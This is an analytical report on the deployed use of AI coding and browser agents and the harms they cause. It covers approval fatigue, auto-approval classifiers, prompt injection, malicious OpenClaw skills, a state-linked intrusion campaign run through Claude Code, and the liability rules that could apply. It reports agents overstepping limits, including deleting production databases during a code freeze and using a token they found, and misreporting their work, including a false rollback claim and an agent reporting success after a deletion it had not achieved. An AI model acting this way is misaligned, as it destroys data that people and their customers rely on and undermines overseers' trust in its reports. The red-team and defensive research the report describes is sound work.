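In the Codex study, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at the same time in the week before 11 June. Within OpenAI, 28.6% of users had five or more running at some point that week, and a person with five agents running can't follow each one closely. The top 1% of the company's users ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. The median was 2.5 hours. These are daily totals, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for single turns. The Next Web points out that every figure in the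 study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting Codex. Anthropic has the same interest in promoting Claude Code.

### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of the February study, manual approval was still the default in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

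Anthropic thinks the rise in auto-approval more likely means that people supervise an agent differently once they are used to it than that they stop supervising it. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, but once they let the agent run, they have to watch it and step in. The interruption figures support this view, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt nearly twice as often.

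Some of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude are also weak evidence that they were paying attention to safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were checking whether the work was going well, and might not have noticed a dangerous command.

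A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. If users interrupt 9% of turns and a turn has ten actions, they interrupt about once every 110 actions. The interruption rate and the number of actions per turn come from different samples, so this estimate is rough. The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity and which probably includes much of the least supervised work.

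Agents can also stop on their own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. In the API data, humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

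### Whether approval protects anyone

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. If people approve almost every prompt, they lose little by switching the prompts off. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were not approving everything by reflex.

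In an experiment described in the August article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get tired of checking. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. In 110 cases, neither the tester nor the classifier would have stopped the command.

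The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But independent research also suggests that people check actions less carefully than finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code later won't reveal that an agent read a password file. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative, and the developers described their own habits.

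Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people supervise agents by setting limits in advance, watching them work and reviewing the results, and that how much they do depends on risk, trust and time pressure. This supports Anthropic's view that supervision changes form. But the researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a permission system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

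These findings suggest that experienced users still supervise the work's direction and quality, but that few people reliably check individual actions, whether or not the agent asks them to. Developers are now handing much of that checking to other models. Auto mode has been the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, reports that its own classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. Auto-approval therefore no longer shows that users have come to trust an agent, since they may simply have kept the default.

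### The arithmetic of rare irreversible actions

In the February API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. One example Anthropic gives is sending an email to a customer.

Only 0.8% of the 998,481 calls in the sample were irreversible actions, but that is still about 8,000. At the same rate, a billion calls would include eight million. The total depends on the volume of use as well as the rate, so if the number of calls grew tenfold while the rate fell by half, there would be five times as many irreversible actions.

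Most of the 8,000 irreversible actions were probably harmless, because most emails to customers are fine. The study didn't measure how often agents get such actions wrong, but an error rate of 1% would mean about 80 irreversible mistakes in the sample.

The study also does not report how many irreversible actions happened without a person involved. Multiplying 8,000 by the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement gives about 2,200, but this assumes that companies supervise irreversible actions as much as other actions. The true number would be lower if companies require approval for bank transfers but let agents read files freely, and higher if they use agents to send automatic replies all night.

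Anthropic's sampling method may also make irreversible actions look rarer than they are from a company's point of view. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that make many small edits count for more than agents that do their work in a few consequential steps. If an agent edits files 500 times on each job and then emails a customer, only 0.2% of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes an irreversible action.

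Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk, from 1 for no consequences to 10 for substantial harm. Most scored low. The higher scores included 4.8 for moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories and 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the riskiest were security tests. But to protect privacy, it removed any group with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use by a single company would not appear.

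## How agents in ordinary use cause harm

Anthropic's API sample shows how often agents take irreversible actions but not how often those actions go wrong. Evidence on that comes from incident reports, security research and surveys, which deserve different amounts of trust. In some incidents, a company involved has confirmed the damage. Security researchers usually show that an attack would work, not that it has harmed anyone. Survey results depend on what respondents call an incident, and the firms behind the surveys often sell protection against the problem they are counting.

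Agents in ordinary use cause harm in five main ways. An agent can destroy something by mistake. An outsider can plant instructions in a page or message that the agent reads. An outsider can also publish an add-on that does harm once someone installs it. A user can deliberately set an agent to attack someone else. Finally, a failure can spread from one agent to another, or appear in many agents at once because they share a model. Agents have also broken into outside systems during testing or training, but those breaches are more relevant to later risk than to ordinary use.

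### Mistaken destructive actions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live system, and despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. It then told Lemkin that the platform's rollback function couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

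This case is among the better established because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts.

When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. That account is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards, when asked, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Masad's statement provides a firmer explanation. An agent doing development work could reach the production database, which holds the data that customers rely on, and the freeze evidently did not block that access. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases that weekend. If it had done so earlier, the same command would have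 destroyed only test data.

Replit's fix protected only its own customers. On 24 April 2026, a different coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent deleted everything in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars, who had never chosen to use an agent.

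According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the production database. The token had no limits on what it could do, and the deletion required no confirmation. PocketOS could have issued a token that worked only for its original purpose, or kept a backup that the token couldn't reach. Railway could have required a second step before deleting a production database. Any of these measures would have limited the damage even if the agent had made the same mistake.

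An approval prompt in the coding tool might have helped less, because few testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected a dangerous command. Crane similarly concluded that written rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* puts the PocketOS outage at more than 30 hours and notes that other people thought user error couldn't be ruled out. User error and a rogue agent are compatible explanations, since somebody left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the agent used it for a purpose nobody had approved. Reports differ on how much data the company recovered. The Indian Express describes a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. The two reports may describe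 different stages of the recovery.

Such mistakes have continued with a newer model. In July 2026, SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent again had unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. One case can't show whether Opus 5 makes this mistake less often than earlier models did.

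A safety instruction can also disappear before the agent acts. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user told an OpenClaw agent not to delete any emails. When the software later compressed the long conversation, it dropped that instruction, and the agent deleted the whole inbox. Giving the agent access to the mailbox without permission to delete would have prevented this, even after the instruction was lost.

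Other reports are weaker or less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work, but nobody has confirmed it. Stein cites mistakes by deployed agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Such an exposure is harder to repair than a deletion because no backup can make the records private again.

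### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions for the agent. If the agent treats those instructions as part of its task, it may send a private file to a stranger. The software around the model may not detect anything unusual, since the agent is allowed to read files and open web addresses. The user may get a good summary and never learn that the agent sent the file.

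OpenClaw agents keep a memory between sessions. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) warn that planted content stored in this memory can influence later, unrelated tasks, even after the user closes the page it came from or ends the conversation.

There is less evidence of actual losses from prompt injection than the amount of research on it might suggest. Stein reports that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Stein mentions these cases only briefly and doesn't separate planted text from other ways of manipulating an agent, so the share of losses due to prompt injection is unclear. Documented cases may also be scarce because victims who never notice a leak can't report it.

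The most dependable way to stop such an attack is to keep the agent from doing anything serious after it reads the text. An agent without a payment tool can't transfer money, whatever it reads. If the agent needs a payment tool, its owner can restrict payments to known recipients or approve each new recipient. Limiting agents is difficult because people want them to use the open web and act on what they find there. Stein points out that general-purpose tools such as browsers make an agent more likely to encounter hostile instructions, and the same tools give it more ways to carry them out.

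### Unsafe add-ons and OpenClaw

An attacker who publishes a harmful skill doesn't need to wait for an agent to visit a malicious page, because the agent's owner installs the skill voluntarily. OpenClaw then loads the skill's instructions with the same trust as its operator's, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

Attackers have used malicious skills in practice. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that delivered harmful software in two stages. It worked through the text the model read, so OpenClaw's filter for dangerous commands never applied. Ying and colleagues report that poisoned skills on ClawHub have turned users' devices into botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Neither account gives the number of victims.

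Such a skill could have been stopped at three points. ClawHub could have inspected it before listing it, but Ying and colleagues found that ClawHub neither checked code rigorously nor verified signatures. The user could have read the skill before installing it. If neither of them stopped it, a sandbox could have kept the agent away from the rest of the computer.

Skills account for only a small part of OpenClaw's known security problems. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 advisories (notices describing a security flaw) filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Researchers filed 73 in the first 17 days (about four a day), 150 in the next 12 (twelve or thirteen a day) and 247 in the last 46 (about five a day). The peak partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, since OpenClaw had just gone viral and a coordinated audit produced the first wave.

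The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the gateway, which passes messages between OpenClaw's other parts. Of these, 54 were of high or critical severity. Another 119 concerned the connections to messaging apps. In a recurring fault there, OpenClaw recognised permitted senders by details a sender could change, so a stranger might pass for the owner. A further 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run. Only 28 concerned plugins and skills, 11 concerned the text the model reads, and one concerned communication between agents.

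Most of these are ordinary software faults that developers know how to patch, which gives some support to the view that agents are an ordinary technology risk. But patches may not be enough when flaws combine. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each of moderate or high severity, that together would let an outsider run commands on the owner's computer. Each part of OpenClaw has its own trust checks, so repairing one part may leave another combination open. The small number of advisories about the model's text is not very reassuring either, because advisories suit specific flaws better than a general weakness in how models process text.

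An advisory is evidence that a system is vulnerable, not that anyone has attacked it. The same is true of Oasis Security's finding, cited by Wang and colleagues, that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent while its owner was browsing normally. Tens of thousands of installations were reachable from the internet in early February, but nobody has published a count of those that attackers entered.

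#### What is in the registry

Xiong and Zhang examined the text of 64,324 skills, nearly everything on ClawHub in June, for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access. They found at least one in 85.06% of the skills. Signs of running system commands appeared in about 58% of the skills, signs of using the network in about 57%, and signs of destructive actions in 1.61%.

The 85% figure measures what skills mention, which doesn't show that they are dangerous. Nearly all the matches came from text patterns, so a web address in a skill could count as evidence of network access. Xiong and Zhang had not yet tested how accurately their patterns identified privileged access. Some skills also need network access to work, such as one that checks the weather. But the figure shows that most skills would deserve some inspection, because a careless or hostile author could do damage with the access they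 mention.

There is little sign that other users provide that inspection. Of the listings, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. Skills with comments showed more kinds of privileged access on average than skills with no feedback (2.92 against 2.32), so a lack of feedback is not a warning sign.

That leaves automatic scanners, which had checked almost every listing. One uses a language model, another analyses the files without running them, and VirusTotal combines the verdicts of many security products. They often disagreed. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills with a verdict from all three, but all three agreed on only 446 of those flagged. The language model scanner labelled almost every skill it flagged "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

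To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged 69 as needing human review. Xiong and Zhang weighted these findings to represent the 276 skills from which they had drawn the sample, and obtained these figures.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flagged skills it caught | Share of its own flags the reviewers agreed with |
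|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| File analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |

Even the best scanner missed almost four in ten of the skills the reviewers flagged. Among skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers would still have flagged 24.16%. The audit doesn't support applying that share to the 37,842 unflagged skills in the registry to conclude that about 9,100 of them need attention.

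The 276 skills are not a random sample of the registry's 65,175 listings. Xiong and Zhang could include a skill only if every file in its latest version exactly matched a copy in an archive that stopped on 20 March. This excluded skills published or updated after that date. It also excluded skills that ClawHub had removed by June, which may have included some of the worst. The remaining skills made up under 1% of the listings from before the March count, and scanners might do better or worse on the rest.

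The reviewers also flagged skills that raised any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, not just malicious ones. The audit is therefore good evidence that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe, but it gives no estimate of how many harmful skills ClawHub contains.

### Deliberate misuse

An agent can also do serious harm when it works exactly as its user wants. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes suspicious activity that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state (SecureWorld, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. It breached a small number of them, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports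 China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

People chose the targets, and Claude Code then did much of the work, from researching the organisations to collecting their data. Anthropic estimated that the agent automated 80% to 90% of the intrusion. That percentage is hard to interpret, because a hundred routine searches may matter less than one decision about which organisation to attack. Anthropic also both observed the activity and sells the product involved, so it has reason to play down its model's part in a crime, but also to advertise the model's abilities and its own vigilance.

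Anthropic could have stopped the campaign by recognising it sooner. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) explains that the number of techniques the attackers used gave little warning. Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although medium-risk attackers used a similar number of techniques. The campaign stood out because an agent coordinated the techniques. A filter that judges each request separately could therefore miss an attack that would be obvious from the whole sequence. The targets' own defences were another chance to stop it. Most of the 30 organisations apparently escaped a breach, but the published totals don't show how much of that was due to their defences, the agent's mistakes or Anthropic's intervention.

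The same Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI for preparation, such as writing harmful software, so many of these attackers may have used Claude more as an assistant than as an independent operator. The share of medium- and high-risk cases rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to study, and better detection of serious cases could also explain some of the rise.

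More recent cases suggest that GTG-1002 was not an isolated experiment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and in most of the cyber operations it describes, agents carried out several stages of the attack themselves. People mostly set the targets and reviewed the results, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and cautions that they are not typical. None of the cyber cases used Anthropic's most capable models, so attackers did not need the strongest system available for this work.

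### Failures that spread

One agent's failure could become a larger problem if that agent passed harmful instructions or false information to others. There is no well-documented case of this happening among agents in ordinary use. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

In one study, six OpenClaw agents ran on separate virtual computers, four using the open model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service, lasting memory and free use of the command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted or responded cautiously.

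Many of the failures came from confusion about whom an agent should obey. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but revealed it when a researcher asked for the text of the email containing the number. The agent that gave away the list also agreed, in a separate case, to delete an email to protect a stranger's secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it erased its owner's email setup instead and reported success, although the message was still on the server.

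In the case closest to a failure spreading from one agent to another, someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to store a link to a rules document that this outsider could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a possible way to influence an agent they had never approached. Limits on what an agent accepts from other agents might have prevented this, as might a rule that only the owner can change an agent's standing instructions.

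Agents also warned each other. When a researcher asked two agents for similar access to files, one refused and the other complied. The first agent later told the second that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and the second said it would stop complying with such requests. Cutting off communication between agents would prevent such warnings as well as the harm that spreads the same way.

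The study shows that these failures can happen with real tools and ordinary conversation, but not how often a typical owner would encounter them. The researchers were looking for weaknesses rather than measuring failure rates. Some agents had unusually wide permissions, and OpenClaw was still at an early stage. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

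Agents could fail together without communicating, because many of them run on the same few models. A harmful change in one model could affect every agent built on it, perhaps in banking and in critical infrastructure on the same day. A developer could limit the damage by releasing each update to a small group first, and essential services could avoid depending on the same model. Stein describes other possibilities, such as financial agents that all withdraw money at once and cause a bank run, or agents that flood emergency lines with calls. Stein concludes that these structural harms, which arise from many agents acting together, are mostly theoretical and have not yet occurred. The database deletions are not evidence against this conclusion, since each seems to have been a separate accident.

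### How common the harm is

Companies that sell safeguards have published the most striking figures on how often agents cause damage. Optro, which has an AI governance business, found that almost two-thirds of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months that led to data exposure, disruption or financial loss. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) reports that the findings come from four surveys of audit, risk, compliance and security professionals between February 2025 and May 2026.

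That share is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that fewer than half of organisations, large or small, were scaling agents. Pilot projects and agents that employees installed themselves could explain part of the difference, and some respondents may have counted a chatbot's mistakes. The twelve months before the earliest of Optro's surveys also reach back to early 2024, when few companies had agents. The survey shows that many risk professionals believe they have a problem, which is much weaker evidence than a confirmed loss.

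Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Cisco, another vendor, that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone might exploit, so the figure does not measure how many skills were malicious or how many people were harmed.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* instead lists 188 actual cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera benefits from a long list because it sells a product called Agent Guardian, and the total is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. The total could also be far too low, because a company that quietly restores its data has little reason to tell anyone. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became widely known only after Lemkin and Crane posted about them on X.

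## Why agents are hard to identify, inspect and hold anyone responsible for

Lemkin and Crane knew which agent had deleted their data. People who don't run the agent themselves often know much less. A website's operator may be unable to tell that a visitor is an agent, or who it is acting for. Customers and regulators usually can't see how the developer tested the agent. When an agent does harm, as many as five parties may each have controlled part of it: the developer of the model, the builder of the agent, the business that deployed it, the person who used it and the owners of its tools.

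### Recognising an agent

A website's two main clues about a visitor are the user-agent string, which names the browser, and the IP address, which identifies the internet connection. The visitor's own software writes the string, so an agent can give the name of an ordinary browser. If the agent also runs on its user's computer, its requests come from the user's IP address, and the site sees what looks like a person using Chrome at home. Even a site that recognises the agent may not know who is using it or whether that person approved the agent's purchase.

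Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could use to check a visitor. Six used Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site check each signature against a published key. A match proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't by itself reveal the user.

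People who deal with an agent by email or chat may also be unsure whether it is an AI. For 21 products, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties this by default. They conclude that most agents do not disclose it, which goes slightly beyond the evidence, since an agent might do so even if its documentation doesn't mention it. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer that deploys the agent.

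Some developers do not want websites to recognise their agents, because a site that can identify an agent can block it. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant. On that view, it need not obey robots.txt, a file site owners use to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and later sued. Perplexity's comparison gives some support to letting agents visit pages, but less to letting them go unidentified, because a shop can ask a human assistant whom they work for.

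A regulator has a harder task than a website, because it usually has to trace an action back to somebody after the event. Suppose hundreds of agents phone pensioners with the same false offer. The regulator would need to connect the calls to one another, then to a product and finally to a person. An agent may also have started other agents to do parts of its work. Chan, Ezell and colleagues pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that no methods existed for determining when an agent had done this. Shutting down the agent that made one call might therefore leave the rest of the operation running.

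### What outsiders can learn about testing

Staufer and colleagues built their index to find out how much the public can learn about widely used agents. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, general-purpose and either popular or made by a major company. For each product they tried to fill in 45 fields, ranging from the company behind it to its conduct on the web. They used only public information, such as documentation and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. At least one other researcher reviewed every entry. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them gave substantive comments.

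Eight of the fields concerned safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no information for 135 of these entries, or 56%, compared with 17% of all entries in the index. The share of missing information was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one.

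For 23 products, the researchers found nothing about third-party testing, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Only four had a system card (a developer's safety report) that covered the agent as well as the underlying model. A report on the model isn't enough, because the agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, for example, an agent disclosed a Social Security number in a way that testers would have missed if they had only asked the model for one.

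A gap in the index may mean only that a company hasn't published the information. The index uses "none found" where the researchers saw no public information, and "none" only where they confirmed that something did not exist. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly but kept the results private, perhaps because they would help attackers, or shared them only with customers. The researchers relied on documents in English and Mandarin, and their data ends on 31 December 2025. Only one of the five products from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the companies behind the others may have safety practices they don't document publicly.

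Disclosure alone doesn't prove much either. HubSpot reports that an outside company, PacketLabs, tested its defences, but it gives neither the methods nor the results. The 135 blanks therefore measure what an outsider can check, not how dangerous the products are. They still matter to buyers, who can't tell an agent with good but unpublished test results from one that nobody tested. The developers' silence when the researchers asked for corrections is a little more suspicious, since a company with good results could have pointed to them then. But many companies may have ignored the researchers' email.

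### Stopping an agent that is already running

Testing before release matters more if nobody can step in later. The browser agents in the index, which ran at L4 to L5, asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, or not at all. Five of the 30 products overall, including Comet and the agent from Browser Use, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

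On business platforms, people had the most control during setup. Eight of the 13 platforms offered an AI assistant for setup, which operated at L1 to L2. Once deployed, agents on six platforms often ran at L3 to L5. The index rates the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, so many customers' agents may be more restricted.

Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. They found none for four products that acted autonomously, including HubSpot's and IBM's. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A firm that noticed one wrong email might have to shut down its whole customer service to prevent another.

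### One wrong email and five parties

Suppose a furniture shop uses a business platform to create an agent that answers suppliers' emails. The platform runs the agent on another firm's model and connects it to the shop's customer database and email account. An employee uses a template to instruct the agent to send suppliers details of delayed orders, and sets the agent to run whenever a supplier writes. One night the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends the wrong one the names, addresses and phone numbers of 400 customers.

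| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model confuses similar names in tests, but not what data the shop would give it | Trained the model to ask when a recipient is unclear, and told builders about the errors |
| Agent builder (the platform) | That the template combines access to customer records with permission to email outsiders | Tested the whole agent, and required approval before it sends many records |
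| Deployer (the shop) | Which data is sensitive, and that two suppliers have similar names | Limited the agent to order numbers, or kept a person's approval for outgoing emails |
| User (the employee) | Which supplier and which details the instruction was meant to cover | Written a more exact instruction, though not caught an email sent at night |
| Owners of the tools | That 400 records left the database and went to an outside address, but not whether the shop intended it | Limited the number of records, or held the email until the shop confirmed it |

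Each party could have reduced the risk, and each can truthfully say it lacked some of the information. The model developer never saw the database, and the shop couldn't inspect the model. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Contracts could make the problem worse if the platform's terms leave all safeguards to the shop and the shop assumes the platform has tested them.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests dividing liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. In this example, the shop had the simplest precaution available, since a supplier asking about a late sofa doesn't need a customer's phone number. The platform could have protected all its customers by changing one template, and it can probably better afford compensation. The employee had little power to prevent the mistake and probably has the least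 money. The model developer's share might depend on whether it knew about the confusion and failed to warn anyone.

The test doesn't settle the case, because the party that could most easily have prevented the harm may not be able to pay for it. But it relies on evidence that a court could obtain, such as test results and permission settings. It also stops all five parties from blaming "the AI", which has no money to compensate anyone.

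### What the law of agency offers

Kolt draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers and company directors. Agency requires two people, the principal and the agent, to agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software gives no such agreement. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American common law, also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". Kolt therefore uses agency law to analyse the problem without claiming that AI agents are legally agents.

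The comparison helps explain what went wrong at the furniture shop. A human agent must tell the principal any facts the principal would want to know, but nobody can reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", so it is unclear how to apply this duty. A human agent also has limited authority and must interpret vague instructions reasonably. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000, without saying which methods are off limits. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that agency law has an advantage here because it provides a way to decide whether an act was within an agent's authority even when the principal never mentioned it. The shop employee never told the agent not to email the wrong supplier, but nobody would think the instruction allowed it.

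Kolt is also concerned about loyalty and delegation. A human agent must put the principal's interests first, whereas an AI agent may serve the company that built it, for instance by using a customer's confidential information to train new models. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, but an AI agent may create several during one task without telling anybody.

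The usual ways of controlling human agents don't work well on AI agents. A share of the profits won't motivate an AI agent unless someone has programmed it to value money, which would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Close supervision is expensive when the agent works faster than people can follow, and it removes much of the reason for using one. The threat of prison or disgrace doesn't deter an AI agent. Kolt concludes that the duties have to fall on the people and companies that build, deploy and use agents.

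Applying agency law too literally could encourage companies to supervise their AI agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt points to another rule that makes principals liable for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. The shop could be liable under this rule if it had carelessly switched off approvals. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

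*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that work of this kind relies heavily on common law and leaves out other legal systems, including civil and customary law. This criticism is fair for the detailed duties but applies less to Kolt's test for dividing liability, because a legislature in any country could ask who was able to prevent a harm and who can pay for it.

### Identifiers, logs and shared infrastructure

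A liability rule is of little use if nobody can find out which agent acted or what it did. Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's more important outputs, such as purchases or requests to a bank. The identifier could link to an "agent card" with details such as safety test results, previous incidents and the companies and people responsible. They also discuss real-time monitoring, which could pause a suspicious action, and activity logs, which investigators could consult afterwards. The company that runs the agent and the owners of its tools could each keep logs, because they see different parts of its activity. In the furniture shop's case, the platform's log might show which supplier the model selected, while the email service's log would show what was sent and to which address.

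An identifier needs to be quite specific. Two customers may run the same product with different tools and instructions, so the product's name alone doesn't show which customer's agent sent an email. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifying individual instances, such as one chat session, just as an aircraft's identity distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another. According to the paper, IDs are most justified where a system could have a large effect, as when it makes payments or contacts people.

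*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) expanded the proposal into a broader plan. It argued that training is not enough for agents, just as drivers need traffic lights and number plates as well as training. One part of the plan would link an agent to a legally recognised person or company, whose name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. Other parts would certify an agent's properties, let people report incidents, and reverse an agent's actions.

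Some of these measures depend on widespread adoption. An identifier, for example, achieves little if the email service doesn't recognise it. But a company can benefit immediately from a system that lets its staff intervene or undo a mistake, even if nobody else has one. Undoing also has limits, since the shop could restore a changed price but couldn't take back 400 addresses sent to the wrong supplier.

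### Privacy, evasion and concentrated power

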